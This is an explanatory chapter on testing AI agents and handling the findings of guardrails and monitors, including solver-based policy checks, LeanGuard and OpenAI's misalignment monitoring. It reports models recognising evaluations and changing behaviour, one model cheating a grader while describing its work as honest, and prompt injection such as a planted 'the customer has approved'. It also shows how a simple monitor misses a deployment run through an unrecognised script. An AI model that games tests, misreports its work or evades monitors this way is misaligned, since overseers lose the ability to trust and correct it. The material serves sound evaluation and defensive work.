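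peralice calls the results tentative, and they come from one environment. The added line might also have worked as a hint to behave well, quite apart from telling the model that it was in a test. A third version, with a line asking for good behaviour but no mention of a benchmark, would help to separate these explanations.

The same post contains a warning about reading transcripts. peralice at first thought the grader had wrongly flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, because the model's description of its solutions sounded honest. But the grader was right, because the numbers in the description did not match those in the code.

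### What a clean result depended on

After a proof, an engineer can see from an unsatisfiable core which assumptions the solver used. An evaluation produces no such list, so the developer has to change the conditions herself and check whether the result stays the same.

The agent's instructions in the test may differ from those in daily use. If the test prompt repeats "never deploy without approval" before every step and the real one mentions it once, the clean result may depend on the repetition. Safeguards may differ too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the model's pre-release tests, describes tests of the model as an agent without the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. Such tests are informative about the model, but the failure rate of the complete product could be quite different.

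A test that stops an agent after 30 steps can't detect harm the agent would do at step 80. Kirgis and colleagues cite research in which cybersecurity agents kept improving as they were allowed to generate orders of magnitude more text. A short test can therefore miss a dangerous ability that a longer one could reveal. The developer should give the agent at least as much time in the test as it will have in deployment.

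**Grader.** Kirgis and colleagues also report a scoring bug that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one benchmark, and overly strict scoring that led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on another. Evaluators who kept the transcripts can correct these scores without running the agents again. The developer can pass her saved transcripts to a second grader and read every run on which the two graders disagree.

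Long runs make evaluation results harder to check, because a few of them can use up the whole budget. *Transect* (2026) presents a tool, built on Inspect Scout, that shows the findings of several scanners on one timeline. Its developers point out that better displays don't make up for too few runs.

### Models that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently in an evaluation than in real use if it can tell that the scenario is staged. This is another condition of the test, and it is hard to vary because it is internal to the model.

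In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use, and asked each model which kind it was reading. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 89% of the time, and the weakest models would do so about 76% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company.

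These figures depend on the questions asked and the source of the transcripts. Questions that worked well for one model could do little better than chance for another, so the researchers chose them separately for each model. When six models judged one another's transcripts from real use, all six rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. More importantly, the researchers asked the models directly. They did not measure whether a model thinks about being tested when nobody asks, or whether it acts on that thought.

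Sometimes evaluators leave clues that the model is being tested. Dubois and colleagues mention that error messages in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark". Researchers discovered this only later. Searching transcripts for such words is an easy precaution.

#### From recognition to behaviour

Findings differ on how much it matters whether a model recognises that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models behaved much the same whether or not they stated that they were in a test, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which increasing or decreasing a model's awareness of being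 tested changed its safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change depended on the model.

A model's written output is also an unreliable guide to what it has recognised. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) distinguishes between what a model represents internally, what it puts into words and how it responds when researchers alter its internal state, and concludes that evaluators have to account for the differences. Searching the output for phrases such as "this looks like a test" will therefore find only some of the cases in which a model has recognised a test.

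Developers with access to a model's internals can look further. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes such an analysis from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state examined each transcript of an automated audit. A judge then scored the evidence from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice.

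| Model | Audit transcripts scored 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

cheema objects that the card gives little idea of how these choices changed, or by how much. That is a serious gap. If recognition made the model more careful in most of the 43%, the audit makes it look safer than it is. If the model merely added a remark that the situation seemed artificial, the audit may still be a fair guide.

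Conversely, Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it believes its actions in a simulation have no consequences. In the cybersecurity incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation, but the systems it broke into were real. Behaviour that looks harmless in a test can therefore be harmful when the model mistakes real systems for simulated ones.

Anthropic treats evaluation awareness as an unsolved problem. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that at least one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

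The developer can partly check her result by running the same scenarios in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one built from real tickets, file names and messages. If the agent behaves the same in both, her result is more credible but not conclusive, because the agent may have recognised both as tests.

### Where the comparison with formal verification fails

Unlike a model checker, an evaluation can't cover every run, even if the developer adds more scenarios. To bring the upper bound on the agent's rate of misbehavior below 0.1%, she would need about 3,000 clean, independent runs in which the agent could have misbehaved. Even then, the bound would apply only to situations like the ones she sampled. Within that bound, an agent that deploys code 10,000 times a year could still make up to ten of those deployments without approval.

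Without a formal requirement, an engineer can't generate controls automatically, the way a vacuity check generates stricter formulas. Someone has to decide what the harmful action would be in each scenario and write a control that performs it. That includes deciding whether preparing an unapproved deployment and then cancelling it counts as harmful. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) has a rule that helps with part of this problem. If the grader requires something that the instructions never mentioned, the task is at fault, even if the agent also made mistakes.

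Finally, the grader can be wrong, and this changes the numbers. Suppose the developer plants 50 unapproved deployments in transcripts and the grader flags 40 of them. If it catches 80% of real ones too, 50 clean runs put the upper bound at 5.8% ÷ 0.8, or about 7%. Planted cases are often more obvious than real ones, so the true figure may be higher. If she has to report before she can repair the broken tool, an accurate summary would be:

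> In 50 of 200 scenarios, the agent could have deployed without approval. The grader, which caught 40 of 50 planted cases, flagged none of these runs. If the scenarios are independent and resemble real use, the agent's failure rate is probably below 7%. We do not know whether the agent recognised the scenarios as tests.

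## Acting on the findings of AI guardrails and monitors

An evaluation gives a developer one result before release, but guardrails and monitors return verdicts continually while people use the system. Every verdict needs a response, such as sending an answer, blocking an action or calling in a person, and whoever responds needs to know what the verdict covers. Guardrails that use a solver can give the most detail because they work much like verification tools.

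### A guardrail built on a solver

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a guardrail called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a written policy, such as an employer's rules on leave. Before anyone uses the chatbot, language models translate the policy into logical rules. As AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains, the guardrail then checks each answer in two steps:

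1. **Translate.** Language models turn the conversation into logic. Facts about the case become premises, and statements to check become claims.
2. **Validate.** An SMT solver works out whether the claims follow from the premises and the rules.

One of AWS's example rules is

(full-time and months of service > 12) → eligible for parental leave

A full-time employee who has worked for 18 months asks about parental leave, and the chatbot answers that she is eligible. Her eligibility follows from the rule, so the finding is "valid".

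Suppose a colleague has worked full-time for 6 months, and the chatbot tells him he is not eligible for leave. His manager would probably agree, but the finding is only "satisfiable", meaning that the claim could be true or false. The rule grants leave after 12 months but doesn't deny it to anyone else, so the solver can find valid scenarios in which he is eligible and others in which he isn't. "You are eligible" would be satisfiable too. To settle the question, the policy needs a second rule: eligible → (full-time and months of service > 12).

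A rule missing from a policy is easy to overlook. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* gives the example policy "Employees with 1+ year of service get parental leave" and labels as invalid an answer telling someone with 3 months' service that they qualify. That finding is correct only if the policy also excludes everyone with less than a year of service. Without that rule, the finding should be satisfiable.

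#### The seven findings

Amazon's researchers describe the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025). An, Bayless and colleagues, in another version of the same paper, define each finding exactly. With M for the policy's rules, P for the premises and C for the claim, the findings are:

| Finding | When it appears | What comes with it |
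|---|---|---|
| Valid | M and P imply C | The supporting rules, and a scenario in which the claim is true |
| Invalid | M and P imply "not C" | The rules that the claim contradicts |
| Satisfiable | M and P imply neither | One scenario that makes the claim true and one that makes it false |
| Impossible | P contradicts M | The conflicting rules |
| Translation ambiguous | The translating models disagree | Up to two competing translations, with scenarios that separate them |
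| No translations | The policy has no variables for some or all of the text | Nothing, but other findings list the untranslated passages |
| Too complex | The text exceeds the processing limits | Nothing |

Like an unsatisfiable core, the supporting rules may be only one of several sets sufficient to justify a finding. An answer can contain several claims, and its overall result is the worst finding among them.

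The guardrail looks for "impossible" before "valid" because, as with contradictory assumptions in Dafny, any claim would pass if the premises contradicted the policy.

A rule without a condition can cause an impossible finding. AWS warns that if someone enters "eligible for parental leave" as a rule of its own, any input that mentions not being eligible produces "impossible". By An and colleagues' definition, the finding depends on where the statement appears. If an employee writes, "I'm not eligible for parental leave, so what else can I take?", the statement is a premise and the finding is impossible. If the chatbot answers "you are not eligible", the statement is a claim and the finding is invalid.

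The greater danger is that "you are eligible" now passes as valid for a part-time employee on his first day. The only clue is the list of supporting rules, which contains that one unconditional statement. An engineer should therefore read the supporting rules for a sample of passes as well as the contradicting rules for failures.

#### Repairing the answer or the policy

The type of finding often shows what needs to change. In one of An and colleagues' examples, a park visitor has $35.40 and the chatbot tells her this is not enough. The finding is satisfiable, meaning the answer is true in one scenario and false in another. She would pay $35.75 without buying the park's discount credits, but a total of $35.34 with $15 of credit. The chatbot can correct its answer by mentioning the credits. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, checked the same answer and wrongly accepted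 it.

In another example, about an airline's refund policy, rewording the answer could not help. A passenger asks whether he can get a refund after the airline denied him boarding and the flight operated without him. The finding is "impossible", and it comes with two rules. One denies a refund to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and the other grants a refund to anyone denied boarding. The policy document lists denied boarding as an exception, but in a different section, and the translation into rules missed the connection.

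The researchers also gave the findings to a language model and let it revise rejected answers for up to five rounds:

| First finding | Answers that became valid |
|---|---|
| Invalid | 83.3% |
| Satisfiable | 68.8% |
| No translations | 40.0% |
| Translation ambiguous | 24.6% |
| Impossible | 0% |

An invalid or satisfiable finding is therefore mainly a reason to rewrite the answer, which software can do automatically. For the other three findings in the table, somebody usually needs to look at the policy.

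These percentages count answers that the guardrail accepted, and a model that keeps rewriting until it passes may produce a wrong answer that the guardrail accepts. A separate test of this risk included 14 questions that human annotators had judged unanswerable from the source text. After up to ten rounds of revision, the guardrail accepted an answer to one of them. A panel of three language-model judges, used in the same way, accepted answers to nine, and three other methods accepted answers to all 14.

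### What "99% accuracy" means

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The announcement doesn't define accuracy. Bayless and colleagues report that *soundness* exceeds 99%, which they define as

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)

An and colleagues give the counts behind this figure. They tested the guardrail three times on each of 563 answers:

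| | Approved as valid | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 |
| Other answers | 10 | 548 |

Ten wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions give a soundness of 99.4%. But the guardrail recognised only 14.9% of the correct answers, the measure that best fits the phrase "detecting correct responses". It was right in 42.4% of all decisions, which is accuracy in the ordinary sense. A guardrail that never approved anything would have a soundness of 100%, just as a gate that blocks every deployment satisfies G(run → ok). The researchers acknowledge that a guardrail can raise its soundness by abstaining, and they also report the other measures.

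A developer who receives a "valid" verdict needs to know how often such verdicts are wrong. In this test, 10 of 179 were wrong, or 5.6%. About two-thirds of the chatbot's answers were correct, and that error rate would be higher with a less reliable chatbot. If only half the answers were correct, about one "valid" verdict in nine would be wrong.

The guardrail's low approval rate may still be acceptable. AWS intends it for regulated industries, where a wrong "you qualify" can do more harm than a delay, and an unapproved answer can go back for revision or to a person. The panel of three language-model judges approved 366 correct answers, more than twice as many as the guardrail, but also approved 30 wrong ones. The choice between them depends on how much harm a wrong approval does.

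Nobody had reviewed the translated policies in this test. When someone spent several hours correcting the airline's policy, correct approvals rose from 11 to 20 of 44, and wrong approvals fell from 2 to 0 of 18. That is a clear improvement, but with only 18 cases, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be 15%.

### When the translation is wrong

The solver's reasoning is the reliable part of the system, but its verdict can still be wrong if a language model mistranslates the policy or the answer.

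Suppose the model translates "more than 12 months" as "at least 12 months". The employee with 18 months' service still gets the right verdict. Only someone with exactly 12 months gets the wrong one, so an engineer should test exactly 12 months as well.

*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) studies translations that differ in meaning from a trusted version but lead to the same verdict, so the verdict alone can't reveal the error. The researchers trained a language model to detect these errors, using an SMT solver to label examples and adding deliberate mistakes such as a reversed comparison. Given one faithful translation and one faulty one, the trained model rated the faithful one higher about 96% of the time, compared with 86% for a score based on agreement among five translations and 50% for guessing.

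But the trusted version may itself be a misreading of the text. A panel of language models judged what each text meant in a set of disputed cases. Against the panel's majority, the trained checker scored 68%, while an ordinary language-model judge scored 78%. The checker is therefore much better at recognising a match with a reference than at working out what the policy's author intended.

Automated Reasoning checks also uses agreement, by default requiring three translations of each answer to match. Compared with a single translation, this cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but also cut correct approvals from 317 to 169. Three models can still make the same mistake, especially if the policy is unclear.

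In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then use a solver to compare the two logical versions. If they differ, the method identifies the step that probably went wrong and tries to repair it. Agreement is weaker evidence of a correct translation than a difference is of an error. In a comparison by Singh and colleagues that included only errors that leave the verdict unchanged, a check of this kind scored 58%.

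#### Choosing which way to be wrong

If a requirement is ambiguous, an engineer can at least choose the safer error. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, use the example "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated". A language model might produce several versions of this rule, including:

1. Both sides present certificates, and the request carries a signed payment token.
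2. Both sides present certificates.
3. The request carries any valid credential.

The right translation depends on how someone will use it, since each version implies the next. A company that enforces the rule needs a version strong enough to guarantee what the requirement means. A customer who relies on the rule should assume only what the requirement certainly implies.

In this method, a solver sorts the candidates by strength. Moving from stronger to weaker candidates, a language model then judges at each step whether the extra cases the weaker one allows still meet the requirement. If the model wrongly rejects those cases, the company is left with a stricter rule than it needs, but a violation can get through only if the model wrongly accepts them.

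In 20 cases that experts judged, this method never chose an unsafe version, while a majority vote among the candidates did so five times. The researchers then applied the method to 152 more statements and inspected the suspicious results by hand. Three of those were unsafe, and there may be others among the results they didn't inspect.

#### Checks before the policy goes live

Some mistakes in a formalized policy can be detected without knowing what its author meant. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that automatically rejects contradictory and vacuous policies and leaves questions of meaning to a language-model judge. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) adds a coverage check, which tests whether every relevant requirement in the text has at least one formal rule. AWS produces a similar report that links each rule to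 the sentences it came from, so someone who knows the policy but not the logic can review it.

Coverage also matters after release. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the guardrail may return "valid" but will probably list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated. Software that acts on the finding therefore has to read that list as well as the verdict.

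### Checking actions instead of answers

An agent's tool call is already structured data, such as "cancel order 417", so a guardrail that checks calls doesn't need a language model to translate them. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, present a guardrail of this kind, written in the proof assistant Lean. It checks each call against the company's records before the call takes effect. Text from a web page or a tool doesn't count as evidence, so an attacker can't get a call approved by planting the sentence "the customer has approved".

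LeanGuard allows a call only if all of these conditions hold:

- at least one rule permits it
- it meets every requirement that applies
- no rule forbids it
- every check runs without an error

Rules can refer to the past, such as whether a condition has held ever since some event. Under one rule, a customer's confirmation applies to one exact action, works once and expires if she revokes it. A rule like this would have stopped the approval gate from accepting a withdrawn approval. The researchers also proved in Lean that the program's decisions match the logical meaning of the rules.

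The LeanGuard evaluation used five fairly small language models on τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. The agents made at least 33 calls that broke the formal policy and changed a record when they ran without the guardrail, and none when they ran with it. LeanGuard blocks whatever its policy forbids, so the zero follows from the design and isn't evidence that the policy is right. A language model drafted the policy, people corrected it by hand, and it covers only the requirements that a check on tool calls can enforce.

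#### Explaining a refusal to an agent

LeanGuard gives its explanations to the agent, which makes their effect easy to measure. A refusal can include the name of the broken rule and a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". The rule's name comes from the verified program, but the hint is ordinary, unverified text.

| | Bare refusal | Refusal with rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
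| Refused actions that the agent later completed properly | 34 of 620 (5.5%) | 48 of 526 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Without the guardrail, agents completed 72.7% of tasks. The increase in properly completed actions was statistically significant, but the difference in completed tasks between the two kinds of refusal was not. A low completion rate is partly desirable, because many refused actions should never go ahead.

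LeanGuard can also search for a permitted call close to the refused one and prove that the policy allows it. It found one for 88 of 252 refusals caused by a wrong value, usually one that would send the refund to the original payment method. The researchers ran this search on recorded refusals, so the agents never saw the suggestions.

In a second benchmark, DTap, attackers gave the agents harmful instructions directly, and LeanGuard reduced their success rate from 57.9% to 5.9%. Success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the test used a very strict policy that let agents read records but not change them. The telecom tasks are a fairer test because they seldom require changes. On those tasks, the attack success rate fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 75%.

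LeanGuard doesn't check what an agent writes to a customer. Attacks that cause harm through that text alone still succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel cases, compared with 41.0% without the guardrail.

### Explaining a monitor's flag

Many harms are too varied for written rules, so developers also use monitors that are classifiers or language models. These have no rules to cite. They can offer a reviewer four kinds of explanation:

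| Explanation | Use to the reviewer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Puts the flags in order | Gives no reason that she could check |
| Highlighted passage | Takes her to the right place in a long transcript | The passage may not have caused the flag |
| Written rationale | Supplies context in a sentence or two | It can be plausible and wrong |
| Minimal set of inputs that fixes the verdict | Shows what was enough for the flag | Exact computation is impractical for large models |

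The last is known as a formal abductive explanation. It is a set of input values that guarantees the verdict whatever the other inputs are, and from which nothing can be removed. Suppose a very simple monitor for unapproved deployments adds up points and flags any action with five or more:

| Sign in the record | Points |
|---|---|
| Deployment command | 3 |
| No approval message | 2 |
| Outside office hours | 1 |
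| The word "urgent" | 1 |

An action with all four signs scores 7. The flag has two minimal explanations. One is the command together with the missing approval, the combination the developer intended to flag. The other is the command, the late hour and the word "urgent", so the monitor would flag an urgent night-time deployment even if a reviewer had approved it.

This kind of explanation also works when a monitor finds nothing. Without a deployment command, an action can score at most 4, so the absence of that command is enough to guarantee no flag. If the agent deploys through a script that the monitor doesn't recognise as a deployment command, nothing else in the record can trigger a flag. The other three kinds of explanation would probably not expose this gap.

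*Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern) uses a closely related definition, which also requires the inputs to be part of a cause of the verdict. They show that it can explain an answer such as "no tumor". Exact computation is feasible only for very small images, but they report that fast approximations come very close except on convoluted inputs. Explaining the verdict of a monitor that reads transcripts is harder, because even if only 20 words can vary and each could be any of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ versions to rule out.

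#### Testing a highlight or a rationale

A reviewer can test a highlighted passage by rerunning the monitor twice, once without the passage and once with only the passage. If the flag remains without the passage, the rest of the text is enough to trigger it. If the flag disappears when only the passage is left, the passage isn't enough to trigger it alone. Either result affects what she should read next, but neither means the flag is wrong.

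She can test a rationale in the same way. If the monitor's stated reason for flagging an action is that the reviewer had withdrawn approval, she can edit the transcript so that the approval stands and run the monitor again, several times if its answers vary. If the monitor still flags the action, the rationale is at best incomplete.

A language model can reach the right verdict through flawed reasoning, as Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026) note in *VERICOT*, so rationales need this kind of test. Their method translates each step of the reasoning into logic and checks whether it follows. This detects a bad argument, but only a rerun can detect a good argument that had nothing to do with the model's verdict.

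The verdict may also be wrong. Sankar and colleagues used a language model to judge τ²-bench episodes, then audited 88 episodes that the model had flagged even though LeanGuard had approved every call. Some flags pointed to requirements missing from the formal policy, but others were mistakes. For example, the model flagged 18 activations of phone roaming, although the records showed that the phone line was abroad.

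### How many flags a team can read

Suppose a monitor checks a million actions, of which 10 are harmful. It detects 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

- harmful actions flagged: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- harmless actions flagged: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The reviewer gets about 1,009 flags, and only about one in 112 is real. Google allows at most one in ten reports from its code checks to lead to no useful action. Here, more than 99 in 100 flags are false, so a reviewer could easily come to expect every flag to be false.

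Reviewing the flags takes her 84 hours at five minutes each, or 8.4 hours if an explanation lets her decide in thirty seconds. The saving is worthwhile only if she still recognises harmful actions, but she can miss some and still find more in the same time. In 8.4 hours at five minutes each, she can read 101 flags, which on average contain 0.9 of the nine harmful actions. At thirty seconds each, she can read them all, so even if she misses a third of the harmful actions by rushing, she finds six.

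A second automatic check can save more time than a better explanation. If it forwards 90% of the real flags and 5% of the false ones, about 58 flags remain, and reviewing them at five minutes each takes under five hours. Adding the check means missing about one more action. These figures assume that the two checks make different mistakes. If the same misleading words cause errors in both, the second will forward many more than 5% of the false flags.

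#### Triage at OpenAI

OpenAI monitors its own internal use of AI agents in several stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them in this order:

1. activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state
2. a reviewer based on a language model
3. an investigative agent
4. an automated investigation
5. a response by people

The reason for this order is the same as in the second check above. A probe takes very little compute, so it can cover a large amount of activity, while an agent that investigates individual cases is practical for only a small part of it.

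An earlier account, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026), reports that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents had analysed tens of millions of records in five months. Only about 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts that required human review, and none raised alerts at the highest level. Many of the 1,000 came from OpenAI's own deliberate tests.

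At about seven alerts a day, a reviewer could spend an hour on each, so a complete file with the transcript, the flagged passage and the results of any reruns matters more than a thirty-second summary. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor examined sessions after they ended. This gives reviewers time to investigate, but it can't stop a harmful deployment. Stopping one requires a guardrail that holds the action until someone approves it.

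A short list of alerts doesn't show how much the monitor missed. LLMBase reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported independently. That is encouraging, but this comparison can't reveal misses that employees didn't notice either.

Reading unflagged records at random is a poor way to find rare failures. In the example with a million actions, one harmful action remains among about 999,000 unflagged ones, so a random sample of 1,000 would include it about once in a thousand tries. Sampling from records that are more likely to contain failures helps somewhat. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the company's rules for model behaviour. Doubling the odds helps reviewers find common faults, but they would still almost certainly miss the one harmful action.

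A monitor needs positive controls for rare failures, just as an evaluation does. OpenAI's October account lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, as well as audits of current traffic. Recorded incidents are especially valuable because nobody designed them to be found. A team with few incidents of its own can start with near misses, such as an unapproved deployment that failed only because a server was down.
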